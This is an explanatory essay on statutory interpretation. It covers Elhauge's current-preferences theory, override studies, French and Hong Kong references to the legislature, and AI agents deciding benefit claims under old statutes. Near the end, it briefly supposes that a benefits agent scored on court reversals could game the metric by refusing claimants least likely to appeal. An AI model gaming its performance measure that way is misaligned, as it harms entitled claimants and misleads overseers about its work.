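In *The Choices Justices Make* (1998), Lee Epstein and Jack Knight studied notes from the justices' private conferences. In about 70 per cent of the discussions they examined, all from a single term, someone mentioned what other parts of government wanted or were likely to do. This suggests that the justices often thought about the subject. But one term is a small sample, and a justice who mentions Congress may then vote without regard to it. Some of these remarks may also have been ordinary legal arguments, such as a reference to a later amendment.

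Studies of judges' votes have reached conflicting results. In 1992 Pablo Spiller and Rafael Gely analysed the Supreme Court's decisions on labour relations from 1949 to 1988. They used a statistical model to test whether the justices were free to choose the results they preferred or were limited by the views of Congress. They concluded that Congress did constrain the Court.

Jeffrey Segal published a more sceptical study in 1997 of individual justices' votes in civil rights and civil liberties cases about statutes. He tested several assumptions about which members control what Congress can pass. If justices feared an override, their votes should have moved towards Congress when their views lay outside the range it would accept. Segal found slight evidence of this at best, and thought other explanations fitted that evidence better. He thought the justices could nearly always vote as they liked.

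In 2003 Mario Bergara, Barak Richman and Spiller reanalysed Segal's data with a method closer to the one in the labour study and found that the justices did adjust to Congress and the president. Since the two studies reached opposite conclusions from the same votes, the result probably depends heavily on how researchers model Congress. Garrett's doubts about predicting legislation apply to researchers as much as to judges.

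Even if judges' votes move with Congress, the reason may not be the one Elhauge gives. Suppose three hypothetical judges must interpret the 1970 statute, which courts currently read as 25. The first always follows his or her own preference. The second does the same but avoids any reading that Congress would override. The third follows current enactable preferences. As before, the chambers bargain freely and the president signs whatever they pass.

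| Judge's own preference | What the two chambers want | Follows own preference | Avoids an override | Follows current preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 and 80 | 25 | 65 | 65 |
| 30 | 40 and 80 | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| 70 | 60 and 80 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 70 | 40 and 80 | 65 | 65 | 45 |

In the first two rows, the judge who fears an override and the judge who serves Congress choose the same reading, so a researcher who sees only their decisions can't tell them apart. In the third row all three agree, so the decision is no evidence of their motives. Only the last row distinguishes avoiding an override from serving Congress. There the chambers are far enough apart that a reading of 65, which the judge likes, would survive. The judge who fears an override chooses 65, while the judge who serves Congress chooses 45, the reading closest to the bill that would have passed.

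Few studies look for cases like the one in the last row. Brian Sala and James Spriggs moved toward this in 2004 by concentrating on cases where fear of an override and personal preference predicted different votes. They argued that earlier tests had included many cases where the two predicted the same vote. They found no support for the idea that justices vote strategically to avoid overrides, but their test was not designed to detect a judge who sincerely follows Congress.

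Other causes could produce the same pattern. A change in public opinion may influence both the justices and the voters who elect Congress. A president whose party controls the Senate can appoint justices who share the party's views. In either case, the justices' votes would match Congress's preferences even if no justice considered them.

Elhauge thinks the record of overrides counts against the idea that judges merely try to avoid them. If that were their aim and they could predict Congress perfectly, overrides would never happen, yet they do. If their predictions were imperfect, they should be overridden more often when their politics differ from those of Congress, but Elhauge cites research that found no such increase. Most overrides are neither partisan nor controversial. Courts also sometimes invite Congress to reverse them, which makes little sense if they are trying to protect the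 result they prefer.

He adds that a self-interested judge would have easier ways to escape an override. The Supreme Court can decline to hear most cases, so it could avoid those in which it disagreed with Congress. If Congress overrode a decision anyway, the justices could also interpret the new statute to suit themselves. But Congress can punish judges without overriding them, for example by cutting budgets or limiting the cases that courts may hear. A judge might therefore follow Congress out of fear even when an override is unlikely.

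These points weaken the model of a judge who thinks only about overrides, but they don't establish Elhauge's alternative. He explains an override by supposing that the court followed clear words, followed the enacting legislature's wishes, misjudged current preferences, or wanted to make Congress respond, so almost any override can fit his theory.

Garrett also doubts that judges could have developed such an elaborate set of rules without knowing what the rules were for. A judge who believed in following current preferences would have little reason to hide it when a later statute supported the reading, since courts already accept such statutes as evidence. In *Bob Jones*, Powell openly relied on later action by Congress. The Supreme Court of the 1970s and early 1980s often used such evidence, but relied on it much less after Rehnquist became chief justice in 1986.

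## Can the current legislature simply be asked?

Judges who study later statutes, failed bills and agency rules are trying to infer what people still in office want. Asking them would seem simpler. Revolutionary France required its judges to ask the legislature in some cases, and China has a similar arrangement for Hong Kong.

### When French judges had to ask

The French revolutionaries distrusted judges because the highest royal courts had issued general rules and obstructed reform. A law of August 1790 required courts to turn to the legislature whenever they thought a law needed interpreting or a new one needed to be made. Lawyers call this the *référé législatif*, or reference to the legislature.

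A second law that year created a national court, the Tribunal de cassation, to quash judgments that broke the law. If it had quashed two judgments in a case and a third court still decided the same way, the question had to go to the legislature, which would declare by decree what the law meant.

The legislature then in office gave the answer. The assembly that passed these laws had barred its own members from sitting in the next one, so a court that asked in early 1792 about a law of 1790 was asking an assembly with none of the members who had passed it.

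The parties also had to wait, because a compulsory reference came only after three judgments and two successful appeals, and the legislature was occupied with a revolution and soon a war. Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, who helped to draft the Civil Code, also objected in 1801 that legislators who step into a dispute between private people are as easy to mislead as judges.

Article 4 of the French Civil Code, adopted in 1804, made judges liable to prosecution if they refused to decide a case because the law was silent, obscure or incomplete. Compulsory reference to the legislature survived a little longer in other forms. In 1807 the task of interpretation passed to the government, and in 1837 a new law gave the Court of Cassation the final word on the point of law once it had quashed a second decision in the same case.

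### A decision on Hong Kong's Basic Law

China's National People's Congress passed the Basic Law, in effect Hong Kong's constitution, in 1990. Article 158 gives the power to interpret it to the Congress's Standing Committee, a smaller body that meets between the annual sessions. Hong Kong's courts may interpret the Basic Law in the cases before them. But if a final judgment depends on a provision about the central government's responsibilities or its relationship with Hong Kong, the Court of Final Appeal must first ask the committee what the provision means. The committee can also issue an interpretation when the court hasn't asked for one.

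It did so in 1999, after the court decided *Ng Ka Ling*, a case about children born in mainland China to Hong Kong residents. Article 24 gives such children the right to live in Hong Kong, while Article 22 requires people from other parts of China to get approval before they enter. The court held that Article 22 did not apply to people who already had the right to live there. It didn't consult the committee, because it considered Article 24 the main provision in the case. In a companion case, it held that a child qualified even if the parent became a permanent resident only after the birth.

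The Hong Kong government estimated that the rulings would entitle about 1.67 million people to move to the city within ten years, when its population was under seven million. It asked Beijing for help, and five months after the rulings the Standing Committee rejected both readings. The committee said it was stating the original legislative intent, but it cited a set of opinions from 1996, six years after the Basic Law passed. Its answer was good evidence of what the authorities wanted in 1999 but much weaker evidence of what the Congress had wanted in 1990.

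Article 158 protects earlier judgments, so the children who had won in January kept their rights. For everyone else, the court accepted that the interpretation stated what the law had meant since it took effect in 1997. Some of those people had not sued because officials had told them in writing that they didn't need to, and in 2002 the court gave some of them a partial remedy.

A reference can be quick. When the court made its first request to the committee, in a 2011 case about a debt owed by the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the answer took eleven weeks. But people who answer quickly are more likely to know who will win. In November 2016 the committee interpreted the rules on oaths of office while a judge was considering whether two newly elected legislators should lose their seats for altering their oaths. The judge disqualified them eight days later and wrote that he would have done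 so without the interpretation. Even so, the committee could see whom its words would affect, which legislators usually can't when they pass a general law.

### American acts to explain acts

American legislatures also used to interpret earlier laws. Zhang (2024), in *Legislative Statutory Interpretation*, identified 2,497 laws that did this between 1665 and 2020, at every level from colonial assemblies to Congress. Many had titles such as "An Act to explain an Act". In 1842, for example, Rhode Island explained an earlier act that required a prayer at the opening of each legislative session.

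The practice came from Britain. Lawmakers used it to guide the officials applying a law, and judges accepted it and sometimes encouraged it. Judges increasingly resisted it in the mid-nineteenth century, as calls for judicial independence grew, but it continued for decades.

When a legislature passed an explanatory act, it claimed not to be changing the law. If people believed that, the act could govern events that had already happened. Legislatures therefore had a reason to present amendments as explanations, and Zhang found that they sometimes did.

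Several of the explanations came only a year after the original law. In 1843, for example, Vermont interpreted an 1842 act on public accounts. Many of the same members were probably still in office, so the enacting and current legislatures were nearly the same. The difference between the two matters more with older laws. According to Zhang, the original intent that legislatures announced was often a fiction, mixed with the views of later interpreters.

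### Deciding first and asking afterwards

A court can spare the parties the delay by deciding their case before asking the legislature. Christiansen and Eskridge propose letting six Supreme Court justices certify a statutory question to Congress. If committees in both chambers then reported a bill to override the ruling, each chamber would vote on it under fast-track procedures, without a filibuster.

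Without the filibuster, Congress might give an answer that it could not have enacted as an ordinary bill. In the earlier example with seven legislators, a bill needed five votes. Under the proposal it would need only four, so it could pass without the moderate whose vote was needed for the original statute.

### Choosing the reading that Congress is likelier to correct

Elhauge's preference-eliciting default rule needs no new procedure. The court chooses the reading that the legislature is more likely to correct if the court is wrong. Some contract-law rules work in a similar way, penalising a party for withholding information so that it will put its real terms in writing. Contracting parties have to state their terms before they sign, but Elhauge points out that a legislature can also override the court's reading afterwards.

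Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules*, uses the idea to explain why many canons, the traditional rules of thumb for reading statutes, lead to results that the legislature probably doesn't want, that make poor policy, and that expose the court to an override. The rule of lenity, for example, resolves ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, though most legislators might prefer the harsher reading. But if a court wrongly adopts the harsher reading, defendants have little hope of getting Congress to change it, whereas prosecutors who lose have a much better chance of getting a new statute.

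The method makes sense only under these conditions:

- The text leaves at least two plausible readings.
- The court is really uncertain which of them the enacting or current legislature would prefer.
- The legislature did not want to leave the question to a court or an agency.
- The legislature is likely to correct the chosen reading if it is wrong.
- It is much less likely to correct the other reading.
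- The harm done before the correction is tolerable.

Suppose a court has to choose between reading A, which is probably right, and reading B, which Congress would probably correct if it were wrong:

| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is right | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of correction if it is wrong | 5% | 80% |
| Chance that it is wrong at first | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that it is wrong and stays wrong | 0.4 × 0.95 = 38% | 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% |

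Reading B is the better choice, although it is more likely to be wrong at first. If Congress were equally likely to correct either reading, A would be better because it is wrong less often. If Congress has a 5 per cent chance of correcting A, B is better only if its chance of being corrected is above about 37 per cent.

Time matters too. Suppose a wrong reading lasts 20 years if Congress leaves it alone and three years if Congress corrects it. The expected time under a wrong reading is then:

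- 0.4 × (0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 20) = 7.7 years for A
- 0.6 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 20) = 3.8 years for B

If a correction took more than about 11 years, A would be better. Some harm, such as a species dying out before Congress acts, can't be measured in years.

Elhauge gives *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) as an example. The Supreme Court ruled in favour of a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay whom the government wanted to try before a military commission. The prisoners had almost no political influence and the government had a great deal. Within four months Congress passed the Military Commissions Act to override the ruling.

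### What Congress answered in *TVA v. Hill*

Elhauge also uses *TVA v. Hill*, the 1978 ruling that stopped the Tellico Dam to save a fish, the snail darter. If the Court had allowed the dam, environmental groups would have needed a new law before the reservoir filled, against the wishes of the appropriations committees. The ruling instead went against a federal agency with strong allies on those committees, so Congress was much more likely to correct it. The interim harm from a ruling against the dam was also easier to repair, since builders can still finish a delayed dam.

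Within five months, Congress created the exemptions committee, a more flexible solution than either stopping every harmful project or letting projects continue whenever Congress had funded them. In 1979 the House added, without debate, the clause that authorised the dam. The Senate first voted against the clause, then accepted it by 48 votes to 44.

The two laws show that even an explicit answer can be hard to interpret. In 1978 Congress chose a general procedure, and a year later it overrode that procedure's result for one dam. The second law also fits Garrett's argument that what Congress can enact depends on the bill that includes it.

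Garrett doubts that the Court's method of interpretation caused the response, since both the majority and the dissent openly called on Congress to act. The case is also an awkward example because the majority thought the Endangered Species Act was clear, so in its view there was no gap for a default rule to fill.

### Do courts use canons in this way?

If courts often chose readings to make Congress respond, overrides should be fairly common. Eskridge's 1991 study found that Congress overrode 121 Supreme Court decisions on statutes between 1967 and 1990, far more than scholars had expected. But Elhauge derives an override rate of only 6 to 8 per cent from the study's data. He says this could be because the Court uses preference-eliciting rules in only about one case in ten and Congress overrides most of those rulings.

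His reply depends heavily on the Court using eliciting readings in one ruling in ten. Suppose Congress overrides 8 of 100 rulings, and eliciting readings are wrong 60 per cent of the time, like reading B. If the Court used such readings in 10 cases, 6 would be wrong, and 8 overrides would be enough to correct them all. If it used them in 40 cases, 24 would be wrong. Even if all 8 overrides corrected these errors, Congress would fix only a third of them, less than the 37 per cent that B needs.

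Garrett suspects that courts use these canons often. Elhauge counts lenity among them, along with many rules about language, such as the rule that a list excludes whatever it leaves out. Judges usually say they use those rules to find out what the enacting legislature meant. Lower courts use them too, although Congress is less likely to respond to a lower court. Garrett also finds the group too broad. For example, it includes a canon that favours Indian tribes, though some tribes now have money and skilled lobbyists.

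She asks why the Court did not use the method in *Brown & Williamson*, where its conditions seemed to hold. If the Food and Drug Administration had won, the tobacco companies would have had to ask Congress for a new law, and they had the influence to bargain for one. The harm to them in the meantime also seemed tolerable, since the agency's rules left cigarettes on the market.

Garrett also doubts that judges can estimate the odds of a correction. Elhauge would have them look for "persistent one-sided political demand for legislation" while ignoring the "political vagaries of the moment". Garrett expects both sides to hire political scientists to argue about it.

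Judges may have simpler clues. Christiansen and Eskridge found that Congress was more likely to override a ruling if the Court had rejected a federal agency's reading, if the justices were closely divided, or if one of them had invited an override. Federal agencies were visibly involved in 70 per cent of the overridden cases, and Congress took their side in three-quarters of those. Judges can easily see whether an agency supports one of the parties. Very few overrides helped prisoners or the poor, which supports Elhauge's explanation of lenity.

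Overrides were also more common after rulings that relied on the plain meaning of the text. That could mean that canons about language prompt Congress to respond, as Elhauge thinks, or that they often produce readings Congress dislikes, whatever the judges intended.

Uribe, Spriggs and Hansford (2014), in *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions*, argue that Congress is more likely to override a ruling the further that ruling is from the views of the legislators whose votes are decisive. If so, a court that wants Congress to state its preference has a reason to choose an extreme reading. But Elhauge tells courts to lean towards the middle when they are only estimating what a legislature wants. An extreme reading is worth the risk only if Congress is likely to respond.

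### Congress now answers less often

Hasen (2013), in *End of the Dialogue?*, found that Congress overrode an average of 12 Supreme Court decisions in each two-year term from 1975 to 1990. The average fell to 5.8 in the 1990s and 2.8 from 2001 to 2012.

Christiansen and Eskridge found many more overrides than Hasen did, with 286 affecting 275 decisions between 1967 and 2011. Hasen had searched committee reports, which discussed court rulings less and less after the 1980s. Christiansen and Eskridge also traced later citations of each decision. By their count, overrides peaked in the 1990s at more than 20 decisions per Congress and fell sharply after 1998. Both studies show a decline, but they give different dates for its start.

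Most of the overrides in the longer list were routine policy updates, some passed decades after the ruling. A tax reform that happens to displace an old decision changes the law without really responding to the court.

The decline could reverse the choice between A and B. Suppose the chance of correction fell in the same proportion as Hasen's averages, from 12 to 2.8. Congress would then correct a wrong B about 19 per cent of the time and a wrong A about 1 per cent. The chance of a lasting error would be 49 per cent for B and 40 per cent for A, so the court should choose A. This calculation somewhat overstates the drop, because the Court was also deciding fewer statutory cases, but Hasen found that overrides fell much faster than cases did.

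Hasen blames polarisation. Democrats and Republicans used to override the Court together, but overrides now tend to pass only when one party controls nearly all of Congress and the presidency. One of his examples is the override of *Hamdan*. If he is right, the odds of a correction depend on who won the last election, which is the sort of thing Elhauge wants judges to ignore.

Later evidence mostly suggests that the decline in overrides has lasted. In 2014 Christiansen and Eskridge suggested watching *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013), which had narrowed protection against workplace harassment. Justice Ginsburg had asked Congress to correct the decision, and Christiansen and Eskridge's data suggested it was a likely target for an override. They wrote that if Congress did not override it that decade, this would suggest a long-term decline. Congress did not override it in that time.

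Support from both parties may not be enough either. Starting in 2010, the Supreme Court narrowed what inventors can patent. According to Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026), lawmakers from both parties have introduced bills to change those rules for nearly a decade, and every attempt has stalled. Some bipartisan bills do pass. In 2022, Congress limited the Federal Arbitration Act, the statute in *New Prime*, so that employers can no longer force workers to take sexual harassment claims to private arbitration.

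Even when Congress does answer, courts may not fully follow it. *How Courts Do and Don't Respond to Statutory Overrides* reports that courts often keep relying on precedents that Congress has overridden. In the original example, if courts ignored a quarter of all corrections, B's chance of a lasting error would double to 24 per cent. That is still lower than A's, but B's advantage would be smaller.

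A court could instead try to make Congress write more clearly. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Bright's Penalty-Default Rule* defends the end of *Chevron* partly by arguing that Congress will now have to be more specific. But as Gluck and Bressman's survey showed, some clauses are vague because Congress wants an agency to decide, so Elhauge's condition about delegation isn't met. Others are vague because Congress lacked time or consensus, which a stricter court can't provide.

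The decline also affects what courts should conclude if Congress does nothing. The Supreme Court has described its readings of statutes as "balls tossed into Congress's court". As the Federalist Society's *Negative Legislation* explains, courts treat Congress's silence as confirmation of their reading, then give that reading unusually strong protection as precedent.

In the original example, Congress's silence after a court chooses B is useful evidence. If Congress would correct a wrong B 80 per cent of the time and does nothing, the chance that B is right rises from 40 to 77 per cent. Silence after A raises A's chance only from 60 to 61 per cent. But at the lower odds of correction based on Hasen's averages, silence after B raises B's chance only to 45 per cent. A court that had chosen B to get an answer would then be protecting it as settled precedent, even though it was still probably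 wrong.

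## Which legislature should an AI system follow when it applies old statutes?

If Congress seldom corrects how a statute is read, whoever applies it first has a lot of influence over what it means in practice. That is often an official who decides claims or permits. Governments could give much of this work to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent would face the same ambiguities as a judge, but it would have superiors, might decide every case of one kind in the country, and would get much of its knowledge of politics from text its developers collected before a certain date.

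### What proposals for law-following AI say about unclear law

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe law-following AI as agents that refuse illegal orders and refuse to carry out lawful orders by illegal means. They argue that democratically passed law is a more legitimate constraint than moral principles from outside the law, and that courts can settle disputes about what the law requires. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, says the central innovation is giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons.

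A system that only has to avoid breaking the law can often stay away from actions that might be illegal. An agent that decides benefit claims can't, because it breaks the law if it refuses money to someone who is entitled to it, and also if it pays someone who isn't.

When the law is unclear, the usual suggestion is that the agent should predict what a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues call this prediction a crucial task. They also ask whether the agent should be a textualist or a purposivist, but leave the question open. Answering it wouldn't settle which legislature the agent should follow, because a judge can combine either theory with a static or a dynamic view.

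Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, treat the method of interpretation as a choice for an AI system's designers. They list originalism, which fixes meaning at enactment, among the options but don't choose one. They expect the law that guides AI systems to update "automatically" as legislatures amend and repeal statutes and as interpreters apply accepted methods. They want systems to obey the spirit of the law as well as its letter, but they don't say whose preferences should fill a gap, or whose idea of the law's spirit counts if the enacting and current legislatures disagree.

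Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges and asks, "how much should the past bind the present?" On the account he takes from H. L. A. Hart, judges have to choose between open alternatives when a law's wording doesn't settle a case. He also discusses guiding a model with a collection of decided examples instead of abstract principles. For benefit claims, the most obvious examples would be past decisions, and a model that learned from them would pick up the habits of the caseworkers who made them. Those habits might not match the wishes of either legislature.

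### A benefit claim with four possible answers

Suppose that in 1974 Congress created a weekly allowance for anyone who gives a disabled relative "substantial care". No regulation or ruling sets the number of hours required, which could reasonably be 10, 20 or 35 a week. A federal agency now uses an AI agent to decide claims, and one claimant looks after her father for 22 hours a week.

The committee reports from 1974 suggest that Congress had in mind people who had given up full-time jobs, which points to 35 hours. In 2021 Congress amended another clause of the same act to give pension credits to carers who provide at least 20 hours. Last year the House passed a bill to set the requirement for the allowance at 10 hours, but the Senate never voted on it. The agency's new head has written a memo in favour of 10 hours.

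| What the agent follows | Best estimate | Result at 22 hours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enacting legislature | 35 hours | Refuse | The reports may reflect only a few members' views |
| The current legislature | 20 hours | Pay | The amendment was about pensions |
| The ruling a court would probably give | Probably 35 hours | Refuse | Few such claims may ever reach a court |
| A responsible official | Unknown | Wait | The official has to choose too |

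If the agent predicts how a court would rule, it indirectly follows whichever legislature the judges follow. Since *Loper Bright*, federal judges look for a single best meaning fixed at enactment, so the agent might put the chance of a 35-hour ruling at 70 per cent and of a 20-hour ruling at 30 per cent. The advantage is that the agent doesn't need its own theory of interpretation. Federal judges make a similar prediction when a case depends on state law and the state's highest court hasn't ruled on the point.

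The agent has to leave some factors out of its prediction. A federal judge wouldn't base a forecast on the chance that a state judge will take a bribe, and the agent shouldn't treat a refusal as lawful because the claimant is too poor to appeal. The agent may also have little evidence to base its prediction on. O'Keefe and colleagues note that published opinions often deliberately omit parts of the reasoning behind them, and a dispute over a small weekly allowance may never produce an opinion.

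Referral here means asking an official in the agency, whereas French judges once had to ask the legislature. It makes a named person responsible, but that person still has to choose between what the legislature wanted in 1974 and what today's legislature wants. If 10,000 claims a year depend on the clause and each takes an official half an hour, that is 5,000 hours of work, or about three full-time jobs. The agent could instead ask once and apply the answer to everyone. That takes little time, but the official's answer is then in effect a rule, and agencies often have to invite public comment before making one.

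Even so, referring a new question to the official seems best. Unlike a judge, the agent has no authority to settle an ambiguity, and it has a superior it can ask first. It can still help by gathering evidence about both legislatures for the official to weigh.

### Elhauge's limits applied to software

Elhauge wrote his rule for judges, so applying it to an AI agent extends his theory beyond what he proposed. In the carers' example, his limits would work as follows.

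The agent could consider current preferences only because "substantial care" is ambiguous. It would ignore opinion polls, the House bill (which shows only one chamber's support) and the memo (which isn't a formal act). It would consider the 2021 amendment, which both chambers passed and the president signed. The amendment is decent but inconclusive evidence for 20 hours. Congress may have accepted 20 hours for pensions in exchange for something else, or left the older words alone because it wanted the allowance to go to fewer people.

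The requirement of official action may matter more for an AI agent than for a judge. An agent can search millions of speeches, press releases and news reports, far more than a judge has time to read, and could probably build an impressive case that today's Congress wants almost anything.

Elhauge's agency costs also take a different form with an AI agent, because the opinions that distort its reading could come from the company that trained it or the officials who write its instructions. An administration could issue a rule, tell its own agent to treat the rule as evidence of what Congress wants, and then rely on the agent's findings. Elhauge accepts formal agency rules as official action, but there is a good case for a stricter test when the same agency writes the rule and runs the AI agent. The simplest such test is to count only statutes as official action.

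Garrett worries about who decides when a statute is old enough for looser evidence. That worry is easier to address, because an agency could publish a fixed cut-off for its AI agent and anyone could check whether the agent had kept to it.

### Thousands of decisions before the first ruling

Suppose 10,000 claimants provide between 20 and 35 hours of care, so their claims depend on whether the statute requires 20 hours or 35. There is a 70 per cent chance that a court will eventually choose 35 hours and a 30 per cent chance that it will choose 20. If one agent decides every claim on the 35-hour reading, it has a 70 per cent chance of making no mistakes and a 30 per cent chance of wrongly refusing all 10,000 people.

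Suppose instead that human caseworkers decide the claims and 70 per cent of them adopt the 35-hour reading. If the court agrees with that reading, they will have wrongly paid 3,000 people. If it doesn't, they will have wrongly refused 7,000. The expected number of mistakes is 0.7 × 3,000 + 0.3 × 7,000 = 4,200, compared with 3,000 for the agent.

The agent therefore makes fewer mistakes on average and treats similar people alike. But it repeats each mistake in every similar case, which may make its mistakes harder to notice. When two caseworkers give different answers to carers in the same position, a charity or a lawyer can see that the rule is unsettled, but the same refusal for everyone at 22 hours looks like settled law. On the other hand, an agency with good records could reopen all 10,000 refusals within days of losing in court.

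Claimants have no reason to appeal mistakes in their favour, so only an auditor or a budget committee is likely to object. The preference-eliciting default rule favours the reading that Congress is more likely to correct. At $100 a week, paying 10,000 extra carers would cost $52 million a year, which a committee might notice. Carers who get nothing have much less influence, so if the evidence were evenly balanced, the rule would favour paying. But an official should decide whether to spend $52 million a year partly to get an answer from Congress, and should defend that decision in public.

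The agent's first guess can also become evidence that the guess was right. If Congress amends the statute knowing that the agency requires 35 hours, a court may presume that Congress approved of that reading. The presumption requires a well-settled reading, but 10,000 identical decisions a year could easily make the reading look settled. Kolt and colleagues worry about a similar circle, in which AI systems shape the law that then governs them. Courts could reduce the risk by counting all the agent's decisions on a point as a single reading and giving it little weight unless an official had reviewed it.

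Uniform enforcement can also change what an old statute does. O'Keefe and colleagues mention research on what would happen if software checked every website's compliance with European data protection law. Rules that regulators rarely enforce would start to have practical effect, even where legislators never meant them to apply so aggressively. The Congress of 1974 might likewise have accepted a 35-hour test because it expected caseworkers to overlook a missing hour in a sad case. An agent that refuses everyone at 34 hours would apply the test that Congress had in mind, but the law would be harsher than Congress expected.

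How officials measure the agent's performance matters too. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes AI agents' recurring tendency to find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without achieving its purpose. If officials judged the benefits agent by how rarely courts reversed it, it could improve its score by refusing benefits to the people least likely to appeal.

### When the agent's knowledge stops

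A language model is trained on text up to a certain date, and agencies may use it for a year or more after that. Suppose the text ends in early 2024 and an agency uses the model to decide claims in 2026. A new Congress and a new president took office in January 2025, so the legislature that the training text describes as current is neither the one that passed the statute nor the one in office.

The same gap affects predictions about courts. A model trained only on text from before the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in June 2024 would still predict that federal judges will defer to agencies. In the carers' example, it might predict that a court would accept 10 hours if the agency formally adopted that figure.

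An AI system's training date matters much less if the system follows the enacting legislature, because the record of what, for example, the Congress of 1974 wanted doesn't change.

An agent can partly make up for this by searching for new law before it decides. Kolt and colleagues list legal search tools among the resources developers could use, and note that some technical methods will respond better than others to new laws and repeals. Elhauge's limits make the search manageable, because the agent has to check only a limited set of statutes and formal rules, not the general political mood. Without a search, errors build up. If Congress takes relevant official action on 5 per cent of ambiguous clauses each year, an agent whose information is 18 months old will be out of date on about 7 per cent of them, or about 15 clauses for an agency with 200.

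Knowing about later events can also be a problem. A model asked what the Congress of 1974 wanted has read the fifty years of argument about family care since then. If recent writers describe such care as work and writers in 1974 seldom did, the model may attribute a modern attitude to the 1974 Congress. Human historians make this mistake too, but a model might repeat it in every claim.

One remedy would be to train a model only on text from before 1975. Such a model could help establish how people used the words "substantial care", much as the justices in *New Prime* used old dictionaries. It would provide weaker evidence of where two chambers and a president would have set the threshold, because the bargaining behind a statute often leaves little trace in print.

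### Do different models read a rule in the same way?

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration in which the AI model GPT-4 ran an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. During an epidemic lockdown, a couple asked to go to the lobby. The model shut them in the lift to protect them, then later, under the same rules, let them out because further confinement might do more harm than good.

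To test such differences more systematically, the researchers took 56 principles from a document Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models and reworded each as a command, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". They then had five other AI models judge whether a chatbot's replies in real conversations with people complied with each rule.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. For two rules, this happened in more than 85 per cent of them. One of these rules required replies to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other required them to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

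Because a single dissent counted as a lack of consensus, the researchers also measured how divided the models were. They used entropy, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that rated a reply as compliant. Entropy is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five models, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

The researchers' first remedy was to tell all five models to interpret a rule in the same way. They wrote twelve sets of instructions: a narrow approach modelled on textualism, a broad one modelled on purposivism, and ten based on the canons that courts use. They tried these on 5,000 scenarios with the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. The models usually disagreed most, or close to it, when they had none of these instructions. Many of the approaches reduced disagreement over a rule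 against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

The second remedy was to reword the rules. This time one model read each rule in the twelve different ways, and a smaller model suggested new wordings that would bring the twelve readings closer together. The researchers tested the results on the same 5,000 scenarios:

| Rule, in short | Average entropy before | Average entropy after |
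|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, family and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large improvements, but some of the agreement came from changing what the rules required. The first rule originally required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the new version only forbids replies that promote or condone it. A neutral history of torture might violate the original but satisfy the new version. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a new wording matches what the rule's author intended.

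An agency can use the first remedy on an old statute by telling its agent to read narrowly or broadly. It mostly can't use the second, because replacing "substantial care" with "20 hours of care" in the act would be an amendment, which only the current legislature can pass. The agency might issue a regulation with that number if Congress has given it the power.

Neither remedy determines which legislature the agent follows. Five models could all interpret "substantial care" as 20 hours, and the entropy of their answers would be zero even if the Congress of 1974 had wanted 35.

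The five models were freely downloadable ones from 2024 and 2025. The best models now in use are much more capable and may agree more often, but greater skill won't remove a real ambiguity in the text. The Supreme Court split five to four over the word "money" in *Wisconsin Central*.

Disagreement between models could still be a useful sign that a clause is ambiguous. An agency could put each disputed clause to several models and refer it to an official if they disagree. Agreement would be less informative, because models can share a bias. All five models in this study tended towards broad readings, so they might agree on some questions that divide good lawyers.

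### From reading rules to estimating legislatures

Models have become much better at legal work. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a widely used set of legal tests. In 2022 GPT-3.5 got no better than a B in law school exams, while OpenAI's later model o3 earned several A+ grades. These skills should help an agent predict how courts will rule, and find and understand old committee reports. But unlike an exam answer, a model's judgment about what Congress would have enacted can't be checked against a marking scheme.

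Other researchers have asked models to answer questions as members of the public would. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the answers often correlate remarkably well with those of real people, though there are some differences. In one study, models judged carelessness much as human jurors do. Both gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, although most scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more.

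A model may therefore be fairly good at estimating public opinion, which is the kind of evidence Elhauge tells judges to leave out. In the carers' example, a model might correctly find that most voters favour 10 hours, even though the Senate would block it. That finding would be more useful to a judge who followed Eskridge.

Predicting how members of Congress will vote would be more relevant to Elhauge's rule, but only if they have a bill to vote on. Even a model that could predict every senator's vote on a 10-hour bill would remove only some of the uncertainties behind Garrett's objection, since it might not predict what party leaders would combine the bill with.

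Overrides offer a more direct test. Researchers could take a model whose training text ended before Congress overrode a ruling, give it the official record up to that point, and ask it to predict which reading Congress would enact. A model trained later would not work, because its training text might include the override. The test would also be limited to questions Congress cared enough about to settle, and those may be easier to predict than the neglected ones where a default rule matters most.

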